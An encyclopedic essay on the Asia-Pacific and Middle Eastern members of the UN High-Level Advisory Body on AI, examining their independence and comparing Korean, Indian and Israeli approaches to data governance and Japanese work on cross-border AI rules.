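# Asia-Pacific and Middle Eastern members of the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

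## The advisory body, its members and whom they spoke for

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 39 experts whom the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened on 26 October 2023 to advise on the international governance of AI, meaning the rules, standards and institutions that countries might share. The members served for 12 months, published an interim report in December 2023, and made seven recommendations in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The members included Arisa Ema and Hiroaki Kitano of Japan, Haksoo Ko of Korea, Sharad Sharma of India, Nighat Dad of Pakistan, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim of Saudi Arabia, Ran Balicer of Israel and He Ruimin of Singapore. These eight work in different ways on data governance, AI rules that function across borders, and rights and inclusion. Their individual contributions to the final report are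 hard to establish, partly because of the terms on which they served.

### Mandate, selection and timetable

The idea of such a body goes back to Guterres's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The main argument for it was that most countries had no part in the existing talks on AI. The members later measured this by counting the countries party to each of seven prominent non-UN initiatives, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the UK's 2023 summit at Bletchley. Seven countries, including Japan, were party to all seven. Another 118 were party to none, most of them in the global South (the developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America). In the UN's Asia and the Pacific Group, 44 of the 54 countries were party to none. Israel belongs to the UN's Western European and Others Group, in which every country was party to at least one.

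Guterres made the same case more bluntly to journalists at Davos in January 2024. He rejected AI governance as an exercise for "the club of rich countries", or for two clubs fighting each other, according to the United Nations transcript, *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*.

The terms of reference required the members to give the Secretary-General two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, was to analyse the options for international governance. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could go as far as detailed recommendations for a new international AI agency. The members also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". Their role was only advisory. Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, an article for Time on the day of the launch, noted that the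 body would have little power itself, though its advice could shape a future UN agency. The members later discussed an agency at some length but did not recommend one for the present.

Guterres chose the members from government nominations and a public call for candidates, seeking a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports over 2,000 nominations and members from 33 countries. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of draft slides, counts more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, perhaps because some people were nominated more than once. One of the 39 members, Amandeep Singh Gill, held his seat because he was Guterres's envoy on technology, and his staff also supplied the secretariat. Donors paid for it, outside the regular UN budget.

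The members first met online on 27 October 2023 and in person in New York on 7–8 December, and published their interim report before the end of that month. They met again in Geneva on 11–13 March 2024 and in Singapore on 28–29 May. Between meetings they held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions, and consulted governments and others in more than 40 engagements, including sessions in Riyadh and Seoul. The final report came out on 19 September 2024, three days before heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that included some of the body's proposals.

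### The eight members

The countries in the table come from the United Nations' announcement of the appointments, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). The original posts and fields come from the biographies in its *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

Evidence of the members' present posts is patchier. Ema was at Tokyo College, an institute of the University of Tokyo, in August 2026, according to *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2026), a membership list from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for a study group on AI governance. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*, an undated list of a government panel on AI strategy, lists Kitano as Chief Technology Fellow, no longer as Sony's chief technology officer. Balicer still held his innovation post at Clalit, Israel's largest healthcare organisation, according to Calcalist's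 *AI will save the humane aspects of medicine, not replace it* (2026), and an undated Ben-Gurion University profile also lists him as Clalit's deputy director-general. For Al-Abdulkarim, the best available evidence is the Internet Governance Forum's undated page *Ms. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim*, which lists her as a member of the Shura Council, the Saudi parliament.

| Member | Country | Post when appointed | Present post | Field |
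|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arisa Ema | Japan | Associate professor, University of Tokyo | Associate professor, Tokyo College, University of Tokyo (August 2026) | Science and technology studies |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Japan | Chief Technology Officer, Sony Group | Chief Technology Fellow, Sony Group (undated list) | AI research, systems biology |
| Haksoo Ko | Korea | Chairman, Personal Information Protection Commission | Not confirmed | Law and economics of data and AI |
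| Sharad Sharma | India | Co-founder, iSPIRT Foundation (technology think tank) | Not confirmed | Digital public infrastructure |
| Nighat Dad | Pakistan | Executive director, Digital Rights Foundation | Not confirmed | Digital rights |
| Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | Saudi Arabia | Shura Council member; assistant professor, King Saud University | Not confirmed for 2026; Shura Council member (undated page) | Computer science, AI and law |
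| Ran Balicer | Israel | Chief Innovation Officer and deputy director-general, Clalit Health Services | Chief Innovation Officer, Clalit (2026) | Public health, medical AI |
| He Ruimin | Singapore | Chief AI Officer and Deputy Chief Digital Technology Officer, Government of Singapore | Not confirmed | Economics, government AI strategy |

"Not confirmed" means only that. The person may still hold the original post or may have left it.

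Other members from the two regions included Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, and Yi Zeng and Zhang Linghan, both professors in China.

### The seven recommendations

The members proposed:

1. An international scientific panel on AI, to survey capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties every year.
2. A twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance, for governments and other parties, alongside existing UN meetings.
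3. An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and standards and to spot gaps.
4. A capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres, offering training, computing power and data to countries that lack them.
5. A global fund for AI, to help pay for such resources where countries cannot obtain them otherwise.
6. A global AI data framework, with common definitions, principles and standards for training data.
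7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

The first two now exist in some form. China Daily (2026) reported that a UN scientific panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

### Serving in a personal capacity

All 39 members served in their "personal capacity", meaning as individual experts and not as representatives of a government or employer. The phrase appears in the terms of reference and at the start of the final report, along with a notice that the text does not imply endorsement by any member's organisation. This claim is easy enough to accept for Nighat Dad, who ran a non-profit group, but harder to accept for some of the others.

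Al-Abdulkarim is the clearest case, because the Saudi press described her role in the opposite terms. The headline of *Saudi Arabia Selected as Member of UN AI Advisory Body*, in the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, named the country as the member, and the article said she "will represent the Kingdom". The same newspaper's *Saudi Arabia Participates in UN High-level AI Advisory Body Meeting* reported that a delegation from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority took part alongside her in the first meeting in New York. When the body met during the Summit of the Future in September 2024, Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Discusses AI Capacity Building at UN Advisory Board Meeting* again described her as representing the Kingdom, accompanied by officials from the same authority, and highlighting Saudi efforts on AI and data. It listed her alongside "representatives from 38 countries",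 though the 39 members came from only 33. None of this is her own account of her role, and the wording may reflect how Saudi media usually write about appointments abroad, though that would less easily explain why officials accompanied her.

Ko described his role partly in terms of Korea's national interests. He chaired the country's personal data regulator, a government agency that announced his selection jointly with the foreign ministry. In Asia Business Daily's *UN Appoints Go Hak-su, Chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission*, from October 2023, he promised solutions that would consider both "our national interests and the future of humanity", and saw himself as a mediator between countries that lead in the technology and countries that consume it. He was more direct by the Singapore meeting, where the members were to settle their recommendations. In Asia Business Daily's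 *Koh Hak-soo, Personal Information Protection Commission Chair, Attends UN Meeting*, he said he would lead discussions in a direction that "aligns the final report's direction with our national ...". His programme for the same two days included talks with Korean companies about sending personal data overseas and a visit to Singapore's data protection regulator.

The remark states an intention to steer the outcome for a country's benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of personal capacity. However, a public official explaining a foreign trip to the press at home will naturally mention the national interest, and a Korean interest in mediating is not obviously at odds with a good report. It's also impossible to say whether the remark affected the text.

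Ruimin He and Kitano left no comparable statement, so the difficulty in their cases comes from their jobs. Ruimin He led the development and implementation of Singapore's national AI strategy, and would have had to return to that work whatever the advisory body recommended. Kitano supervised research across Sony's electronics, semiconductor and entertainment businesses, which plausibly gave the company a stake in how any framework treated training data and copyright. Members who were neither officials nor executives also had ties of this sort. Ema belonged to the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, and Sharma to India's National Startup Advisory Council.

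One could reasonably object that people in these positions could not be independent, because a notice at the front of a report cannot release them from their obligations to an employer or a state. The body responded mostly at Davos, where Kitano told reporters that the members had given their own views as independent individual experts, not those of their organisations. Guterres said that he had given no instructions about what the UN wanted and that the discussion "was not politicized". James Manyika, a Google executive and one of the two co-chairs, said that the only instruction was to be independent, ambitious and bold, and that the debates followed people's expertise, in areas such as safety or trade, rather than any political line.

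This testimony is useful but limited, because it comes from insiders and dates from January 2024, before the members had written any of the seven recommendations and four months before Ko's remark about Singapore. Guterres himself seemed to treat the members as evidence about their governments. When a reporter asked whether China would play a constructive role, he first mentioned the "two very active Chinese members" and then what Xi Jinping had told him. Manyika treated outside ties as a strength, saying that his co-chair, Carme Artigas, had led negotiations on AI with the EU, that he was vice-chair of a committee advising the US president, and that the group's views drew on all such work. That seems right, but it partly concedes the objection, since a regulator or a company's chief technologist who brings useful knowledge from the job is likely to bring the job's interests too.

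It is safest to read "personal capacity" as a limit on what the report commits anyone to, so neither Saudi Arabia nor Sony has to stand by any of it. Readers can infer very little from the phrase about what a given member wanted from the report.

### Who did what

The final report contains almost no record of who argued for what, which makes the members' independence harder to judge. It represents a "majority consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous". A name in the annex is therefore evidence of general support for the report, but not that the person favoured or wrote any particular recommendation. The annex assigns a role to only four people: Manyika and Artigas as co-chairs, and Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake as co-rapporteurs. The terms of reference also provided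 for an executive committee, but the membership lists don't show who was on it.

The working groups are no more help. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Interim Report* (2023) has five of them:

- opportunities and enablers
- risks and challenges
- interoperability (the ability of different countries' AI rules and standards to work together without being identical)
- alignment with norms and values
- international institutions

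It does not list the members of each working group. No public record of a working-group or drafting role has been found for Ko, Ema, Kitano, Al-Abdulkarim or Balicer. Whether Sharma, Dad or He had such a role is unresolved. The subject of the interoperability group suits Ema, and that of the norms and values group suits Dad, but placing them there would be a guess.

The record does include some members' activities outside the drafting itself. Kitano spoke for the group to the press at Davos. Al-Abdulkarim attended in New York in December 2023 and again in September 2024. Ko wrote about the finished report for the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, one of four opinion pieces by members that the UN AI Advisory Body lists in its slides.

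Manyika gave the fullest account of the process, also at Davos. He said that, by one count, the members had held about 400 meetings in just over two months, mostly among themselves. That is roughly six a day, so the figure must include many small calls if it is right. The slides mention only "40+" working-group meetings, and the final report mentions more than a hundred virtual discussions. Manyika described one group on opportunities, one on risks and several on governance, which matches the five groups in the interim report if the last three count as governance.

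When asked what the members had disagreed about, Manyika first described a difference between the global North and South. Many members from the South were optimistic about AI and worried mainly about being left out of it. Members also argued early on about whether to concentrate on present problems or long-term risks, but he said this did not last long. They spent more time arguing about institutions. Some wanted to quickly adopt an existing model, such as the UN's climate science panel, while others wanted to work out first what any new institution would be for. The day after the launch, Ko had described a similar range of opinion, from people who wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to people who preferred a very loose system. The members who wanted to define an institution's purpose first largely prevailed in the interim report, which proposed functions but no institutions.

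Kitano disputed the premise of the question, saying the discussions had been "more like a learning process" than a disagreement. He said someone would raise a point the others had not considered, and the group would go back and accommodate it. Manyika did not say who had taken which side in any of these arguments. Schaake was the only colleague he singled out, for her part in the argument about institutions.

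## Data for AI: Haksoo Ko, Sharad Sharma and Ran Balicer

AI developers need large amounts of data, and much of the most useful data concerns people's health, money, faces and movements. The advisory body's sixth recommendation, the global AI data framework, was meant to let developers use such data without people losing control of it. Ko, Sharma and Balicer had all worked on this problem in their own countries and reached quite different answers.

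### Recommendation 6

Beyond common definitions and principles, the UN AI Advisory Body wanted the framework to set standards for the provenance and use of training data. It also wanted the framework to establish ways of sharing that data, including data trusts, marketplaces for anonymised data, and model agreements for cross-border access.

The members heard in their consultations that many people had proposed wider data sharing, but few of the proposals had produced results. They called the existing market a "wild west", where companies either took whatever data they could and hid it in opaque algorithms, or signed exclusive contracts for it. They also worried that countries would compete for AI business by weakening their rules. The supply of data was very uneven. In health care, about half of the leading data sets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America.

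The members noted that data rights in law are mostly rights to stop something. This makes it hard for a person, and harder still for a group, to allow one use of their data and refuse the rest. They used "data empowerment" to mean any way for people and organisations to allow safe, limited use of their data while keeping their rights over it. In a data trust, for example, a group of patients could pool their records and set the terms of use, and trustees would grant or refuse each request under those terms. GPAI (2021), an international partnership on AI, had already produced a consensus statement on data trusts and was working with two research groups, the Open Data Institute and the Aapti Institute, to study the laws such trusts would need.

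The model agreements could be "techno-legal protocols". Techno-legal regulation means building requirements, such as consent to data use, into technical systems as well as into law. Countries would first agree on a framework of principles, then add protocols one by one. The members suggested that the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which writes model laws on subjects such as e-commerce, could start the process.

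They also specify that the framework would not create new data rights, prescribe how existing rights apply internationally, or change national and regional data protection laws, and that its results need not be binding. These limits make the proposal easier for governments to accept, but they weaken the race-to-the-bottom argument for it, since a country that gains from lax rules has little reason to adopt a voluntary model contract. The more plausible benefit is that shared templates would make lawful data sharing cheaper for those who already want to do it.

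### Ko: a regulator who answers in advance

Haksoo Ko chaired Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission from 2022 to 2025. He is now a law professor at Seoul National University and a senior fellow at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, according to the International Bar Association's *Speaker details* for a conference in November 2026. He also has a doctorate in economics, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Haksoo Ko*. That training shows in his tendency to treat privacy law as a problem of uncertainty and transaction costs.

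Before Ko's term, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) had already described Korea as taking its own path on data, unwilling to copy either American or Chinese policy. Speaking to Jie (2023) for *South Korea strives to set global standards for data protection*, Ko described the EU's approach as comprehensive and the American one as decentralised and focused on particular applications. He argued that Korea needed its own approach because it had many growing AI companies and large technology firms such as Naver and Kakao. He added that his commission was "willing to reflect industry-wide voices more than the EU".

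Ko's commission was nonetheless a strict regulator. Lee (2023) reports in *South Korea's privacy chief reflects on a year of transformation* that it had fined Google and Meta, and that a 2023 overhaul of the law raised the maximum fines. The overhaul also gave people a right to have their data transferred to themselves or to another company. Ko told Lee that the choice between protecting data and using it was a false one, and that the real issue was trust.

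After leaving office, Ko argued in *Innovation and Data Privacy Are Not Natural Enemies* that uncertainty about whether there is a lawful way to use data often holds companies back more than privacy protection itself. The commission therefore stated general principles, published guidance on applying them, and offered companies several ways to get an answer about a particular case.

The main one was the "prior adequacy review". A company planning a new service voluntarily describes how it will process data and what safeguards it will use. The commission compares the safeguards with the risks and, if satisfied, confirms that the plan fits its reading of the law. In return, the company accepts those safeguards and future audits. More than a dozen businesses have used the procedure. One was Meta, which wanted to detect fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' pictures without permission,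 but this meant processing the celebrities' images without their consent. The commission resolved the problem partly by considering a technical feature that Ko calls "temporary embedding", which presumably means the system turns a face into numbers for comparison and does not keep them.

Other procedures allow experiments under tighter security. Korea has approved seven organisations, including its national statistics office and National Cancer Center, to run "Personal Data Innovation Zones". In these secure environments, vetted researchers can keep and reuse data for up to five years, with the possibility of renewal. Developers of self-driving cars and delivery robots have received permission to train on street video without blurring the people in it, subject to conditions such as strict access controls. The commission also introduced "no-action letters", which promise not to take enforcement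 action on stated facts. The first, in December 2025, covered research on the pseudonymised health records of dead patients. (Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, so somebody with the key can still link it to a person.)

Ko took the same argument abroad. On 11 February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, he and the heads of the French, British, Irish and Australian data protection authorities signed the *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025). They promised to work towards a shared understanding of the lawful grounds for training AI on personal data, which might be consent, a contract, a "legitimate interest" or something else. They also promised to:

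- exchange information on proportionate safety measures
- monitor AI's technical and social effects
- reduce legal uncertainty, for example through regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under special conditions)
- cooperate with competition, consumer and intellectual property authorities

A later copy of the statement has 19 signatories. According to Asia Business Daily's *Five Countries Including Korea, England, and France Take Steps*, the participants agreed that uncertainty was a bigger obstacle to AI innovation than regulation, which is Ko's argument almost word for word. The statement shares some aims with Recommendation 6, but it does not mention the UN report or bind anyone to a common rule.

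Korean critics say the system is too restrictive. Park (2025), in *Data Protection VS AI Innovation*, reported a growing view that privacy laws from before the AI boom were holding startups back. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Data innovations and challenges in South Korea* called the country's approach "state-paternalistic", because innovators often wait for official direction and must specify in advance how they will use data. Ko's procedures address the first complaint well but the second only partly, because they make asking the regulator easier but perhaps also more necessary.

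Privacy advocates could raise the opposite worry, that a regulator who reassures companies in private will become too close to them. Ko wants regulators to signal consistently that they will not penalize companies for what they disclose in these procedures. His reply is that the safeguards are concrete and the commission can audit them. Auditing them requires enough expert staff, and the commission had 172 employees in all in late 2023, according to Lee. An agency of that size seems able to handle a dozen or so case-by-case reviews, but it could not handle thousands.

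### Sharma: consent built into the system

iSPIRT, the volunteer-based technology think tank that Sharad Sharma co-founded, is mainly concerned with scale. Sharma was a technology entrepreneur and investor who also sat on several Indian government and regulatory committees, according to The Tribune's *Eminent technology experts from India named to new AI advisory body*. iSPIRT conceived India Stack, a set of shared digital systems for identity, payments and data that businesses and government agencies can build on. Its data-sharing part is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA).

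Suppose that a shopkeeper called Meera wants a loan, and the lender wants to see six months of her bank statements. In the version of DEPA that Indian finance uses, the process runs as follows:

1. The lender sends a request to a consent manager, a licensed company that handles permissions. The request states which records the lender wants, why, and for how long.
2. Meera reads the request in the consent manager's app and approves or refuses it.
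3. If she approves, the consent manager creates a "consent artefact", a digitally signed record of those terms that computers can read.
4. Her bank checks the artefact, encrypts the statements and sends them through the consent manager, which cannot read them.
5. The lender decrypts the statements and assesses the loan.

Meera can later withdraw her consent, which stops further transfers. It cannot make the lender forget what it has already seen.

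iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation* extends this approach to AI. Under "DEPA Inference", an AI system cannot get personal data without a valid consent artefact, because the cryptographic exchange fails. "DEPA Training" is for building models. It puts data from different holders into a "clean room", a secure computing environment, and uses differential privacy to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result. Formally, if datasets D and D′ differ in one person's record, then for any set of possible outputs S, a differentially private process M satisfies

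P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. Each further use of the data uses up more of a total "privacy budget", so ten uses at 0.1 could together raise that probability by a factor of up to about 2.7. iSPIRT slightly overstates the protection when it claims that such budgets "prevent" anyone from tracing individual contributions, because they only limit the risk to a known level that someone has to choose.

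These arguments come from four volunteers at iSPIRT, which Sharad Sharma co-founded. He is not one of the four, though one of them, Subodh Sharma, has the same surname. The arguments are good evidence of iSPIRT's position but only indirect evidence of Sharad Sharma's own. The volunteers argue that India has too few judges and auditors to police AI for 1.4 billion people by ordinary means, and that the people least able to afford lawyers would suffer first. They suggest that regulation should be roughly 80% technology and 20% human in a field where nobody can list every possible failure in advance.

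They were replying to Rahul Matthan, who had doubted in January 2025 that such systems could establish who is liable when AI causes harm. iSPIRT proposes an "AI Chain", a tamper-evident log of the model, data and operator involved in each operation. But iSPIRT accepts in *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0* that techno-legal tools may not be suited to assigning liability on their own. Subodh Sharma adds in *DEPA AI Chain* that the log cannot show whether a system is fair or safe, control anyone who does not take part in it, or replace the legal process. These are large concessions from people who had called techno-legal regulation the only practicable way to regulate AI effectively.

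A log of everyone's dealings with AI also looks like a tool for surveillance. The volunteers reply that it would record only metadata, such as the time and type of an operation, and would give each person a different identifier for each service, so that nobody could easily connect the identifiers. They admit that people in power who bypassed the access checks could still misuse the log. This seems to be the main problem, since metadata can reveal a lot and the government is best placed to get around its own checks.

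The Indian government has taken up the idea, at least as a policy direction. Ajay Kumar Sood, its Principal Scientific Adviser, said in December 2025 that India was ready for a techno-legal approach, according to the Free Press Journal's *India Ready To Adopt Techno-Legal Approach To AI Governance*. He was speaking at a roundtable his office organised with iSPIRT and a research centre at IIT Madras. AI Spectrum India's *India charts techno-legal path for responsible AI governance* reported that an iSPIRT volunteer who runs an AI company took part alongside officials.

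A government white paper followed. According to a summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026), it covers the whole life of an AI system, from data collection to the actions of AI agents, and recommends consent-based data access, audit logs, bias tests and monitoring during use. Its proposals would build on existing laws, such as the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which it describes as largely reactive. White papers create no legal duties, so India has adopted the idea mainly as advice rather than law.

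The language of Recommendation 6 clearly resembles iSPIRT's. "Techno-legal" is the think tank's favourite term, and "data empowerment" is in DEPA's name. Sharma's influence is a reasonable guess, but no source identifies who wrote those passages. The UN AI Advisory Body said that its report "has many authors", and no author is named on the page on data empowerment. iSPIRT's posts on AI regulation came out a year after the report, so they can't have been its source, though DEPA is older. The language could also have come through Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian member whose staff served as the secretariat. He had previously run an international research project on digital health and AI.

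### Balicer: the cost of leaving records unused

Ran Balicer starts from a different problem, that health systems already hold data that could prevent illness but often don't use it. His employer, Clalit, cares for about five million people, more than half of Israel's population, and has electronic records going back to the 1990s. The state pays Clalit to look after its members whatever their income, so Clalit has a financial reason to keep them healthy.

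The best-documented example is a study of hepatitis C, a curable liver infection that many carriers do not know they have. Noa Dagan and colleagues trained a model on the medical history, laboratory results, health behaviour and social background of 492,290 Clalit members. They then applied it to 1,570,296 members eligible for screening between August 2021 and November 2022, and contacted the 2,226 with the highest predicted risk, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Incorporation of a machine learning model in hepatitis C virus screening*.

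In the highest risk group, 164 of 677 people agreed to a test. About 20% had antibodies to the virus, and 77% of those had an active infection. Clalit would have to test about 6.5 such people to find one active case, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Machine learning model demonstrates superior screening efficiency for hepatitis C virus carriers*. Among 53,403 people screened under the standard American guidelines, it took 1,029 tests to find one, or 158 times as many. For everyone the researchers contacted, the figure was about 10, so a hundredfold improvement is a fairer summary.

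The comparison was not a randomised trial. The model had also removed many of the people most likely to be infected from the standard group, which made standard screening look worse than it was, but this can't explain most of the difference. If all 2,226 high-risk people went back into the standard group, with infection rates like those of the people tested, that group's figure would fall from 1,029 to about 215 by a rough calculation, still some 20 times worse than the model's. More importantly, the study measured how efficiently Clalit found infections, not how many people avoided liver disease as a result.

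Clalit now uses similar tools routinely. In ICT&Health's *Our predictive algorithms close 250,000+ care gaps monthly* (2026), Balicer said that Clalit's system reviews every patient's record each night and suggests actions to doctors. For example, if a blood test shows failing kidneys, the system may flag a diabetes drug that is no longer suitable. The doctor decides whether to accept the suggestion, and the patient then gets a text message explaining that AI was involved. Doctors were accepting about 250,000 suggestions a month. In Ben-Gurion University's *The Doctor of the Future Is Already Here*, Balicer said that doctors working with AI had improved outcomes in "hundreds of thousands of cases". The monthly totals count only accepted suggestions, so that claim needs further evidence about patients' outcomes.

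In the opinion piece *Responsible AI-driven healthcare*, Balicer recalls a "recurring theme" in the advisory body's discussions, that adopting AI carelessly is dangerous but failing to adopt it is also risky. He calls the risk of not adopting it "Status Quo Risk" and says it is harder to see. As evidence, he cites an OECD estimate that about 15% of diagnoses in developed countries are wrong, late or inaccurate, at a cost of some 17.5% of health spending.

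The idea is close to what the final report calls "missed uses", the benefits lost when a lack of trust, capacity or good governance keeps AI from being used. The report also uses the phrase more narrowly, for failing to exploit existing data sets, and this sense fits Balicer's work even better. He does not claim to have introduced the term. His argument is right but incomplete, because the OECD figures show how much harm present care does and are little evidence of how much of it AI would prevent. Balicer himself warned, when writing about a hospital system in Taiwan while he was a member of the advisory body, that false alerts could overload intensive care and wear down doctors' attention.

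### Consent, benefit and the regulator

The three approaches differ most over when, or whether, to ask people's permission. Clalit's researchers had already scored the records of about 1.6 million people when they asked a small number of those patients to take a test. Patients could refuse the test, and three quarters of those at highest risk did not take it.

If an outside company owned the hepatitis model, DEPA would require it to get each person's consent before seeing an identifiable record. People who don't suspect that they are infected have little reason to respond, so the screening might miss many of the carriers it was meant to find. Under Ko's approach, the company could instead ask the regulator to approve work on pseudonymised records in a secure zone, and the health provider could link the codes back to names to contact patients. This would preserve more of the public benefit,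 but an official would have weighed the risks on the patients' behalf.

For uses like this one, Balicer and Ko seem to have the better argument. The provider already holds the records, the patient stands to benefit directly, and a doctor and the patient both decide before any treatment. Asking millions of people for permission might not give them much control either. The advisory body noted that managing permissions takes more time, expertise and confidence than most people have.

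The argument is weaker once data leaves the clinic. Balicer told a conference in 2026 that Clalit had decided to make its data accessible to Israeli startups to give them "a competitive advantage in the global arena", Calcalist reported. Patients might well support that, but the purpose is commercial and national rather than part of their care, so they have a much stronger claim to be asked. Favouring Israeli startups also fits poorly with Recommendation 6, which aimed to widen access to data for countries that lack it. DEPA's requirement of consent for a stated purpose looks more attractive here, as does a data trust, which could negotiate for patients as a group.

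Each approach also has a different overseer. Ko relies on an expert public regulator, iSPIRT relies on code that checks permissions automatically, and Clalit relies heavily on its own rules. Every AI tool Clalit uses must pass OPTICA, an internal 77-point checklist covering matters such as safety, accuracy and privacy, according to Jewish News' *WHO names Israeli healthcare AI model among the world's leading approaches*. The checklist also requires monitoring after a tool is in use, and Balicer says that thoughtful regulation enables progress. But an organisation that wants to use its data is not an ideal judge of whether it should, and a checklist like this works best with an outside regulator behind it.

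### What became of Recommendation 6

No UN body appears to have adopted the global AI data framework in the form the members proposed. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* describes the final report as "the blueprint everything else was built from". That is fair for the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, but much less true of the proposals on data.

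UN talks on data have instead moved to a working group of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which the members had mentioned only for its related work. The group includes participants from outside government and has four tracks. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *The future of data governance for development*, a study prepared for the group in 2026, identifies sovereignty, interoperability, benefit-sharing, trust, capacity and cross-border data flows among its themes. These overlap considerably with Recommendation 6, but the group covers data for development in general. The more specific proposals, for data trusts, marketplaces and techno-legal protocols for AI training data, still have no UN process of their own.

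## Rules that work across borders: Arisa Ema, Hiroaki Kitano and He Ruimin

Companies often sell the same AI system in many countries, each of which may have its own rules about testing it, documenting it or explaining it to customers. The UN AI Advisory Body heard businesses, including small ones in developing countries, complain that inconsistent standards raised their costs. The members also feared a race to the bottom on safety, as they did on data. Four of their seven recommendations deal with these problems. Ema came to the problems from a university, Kitano from a company and Ruimin He from a government.

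### What interoperability requires

Different countries' rules are interoperable when a company can meet one country's requirements and reuse most of that work in the next. This doesn't require the same legal text everywhere, but it takes much more than agreement on principles, because two governments can both endorse "transparency" and then require different documents, for different readers, with different penalties.

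Japan and France were both party to all seven of the non-UN initiatives that the members counted, so their stated principles are about as close as those of any two countries. But France applies the EU's binding AI Act, while Japan in 2023 relied mainly on guidelines (Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues, *International Collaboration in AI Governance*, 2023). A Japanese company that follows the guidelines at home may therefore not have met its legal duties in France. The two systems would be interoperable on this point, without Japan having to copy the AI Act, if the company could carry out one risk assessment, use it in both countries, and do extra work only where the rules differ.

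One way to make rules work across borders is to map frameworks onto each other, requirement by requirement. A 2025 Global Partnership on AI workshop in Tokyo proposed such a "dynamic mapping", according to the ITU Association of Japan (2025). Companies can use a map to see where their paperwork overlaps, but it doesn't oblige foreign regulators to accept that paperwork.

### Ema: risk as a chain

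Ema trained in science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. Her personal website, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*, lists a 2012 doctorate on public attitudes to surveillance technologies. She sat on the government council that released Japan's "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" in 2019, and joined its AI Strategy Council in 2023. In November 2025 a Cabinet Office official, Takahiro Sumitomo, thanked her for a "central role" in the expert work on Japan's national AI plan and guidelines, according to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026). He may have been partly polite because she had organised the event where he spoke, but her part in Japanese policy is clearly substantial.

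Ema's most distinctive idea concerns who should deal with which risk. In *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services*, Matsumoto and Ema (2020) proposed tracing each possible harm through three layers: the AI system, the organisation that provides the service, and the people who use it.

Suppose a hospital buys software to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the software misses cases in elderly patients. The developer may have trained it on too few elderly patients. But the harm occurs only if the hospital also fails to warn its doctors of this weakness and a doctor trusts the result without looking closely at the image. Drawing the chain shows that the developer could break it by adding data, the hospital by issuing a warning, or the doctor by checking older patients' images by eye.

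Nobody has to do all three. The Institute for Future Initiatives, the University of Tokyo centre that published the model, advises organisations to choose controls according to the size of the risk, the technical difficulty, the cost and whether they can maintain the controls. Developers, providers and users should then agree on who is responsible for what.

This is a sensible way to find risks that a check of the software alone would miss. It also works across borders, because the chain looks much the same whichever country's law applies. Its weakness is that it relies on dialogue between parties who may be very unequal. A large developer can use its contract to push responsibility onto a small clinic, and the model has no way to settle disputes, so a court or regulator still has to do that.

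Ema applied similar thinking to treaties. In October 2023, the month the UN appointed her, the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting a convention on AI and human rights. The convention would bind its parties to certain objectives but mostly let them choose the means. Ema and colleagues advised that Japan's guidelines and the convention could differ as long as they did not contradict each other. They saw a harder problem in the draft's requirement for an independent body to oversee compliance, which guidelines could not provide. They urged Japan to start discussing immediately which institution could do this, and to train more AI experts for it.

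Since then she has worked mostly on the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and, in 2025, a reporting framework of 39 questions about how companies follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers but does not assess them.

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, seven of them Japanese and four American. Some companies hoped that one report could eventually serve several national laws. But one company had filed about 10 pages and another about 60, and many found the questions unclear. Words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" also meant different things in different reports. When the researchers showed companies a sample ranking, some objected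 strongly, and the researchers concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from taking part.

These findings come from a supporter of the framework. Ema's laboratory led the writing of a handbook for companies that want to report, and one company's representative said he had joined because she invited him. Still, she said at the 2025 event that a report is one condition for earning trust but does not create it by itself, and that filing one does not amount to compliance with Japan's AI Act, passed in May 2025. So even in Japan, the international framework and the national law are not yet fully aligned.

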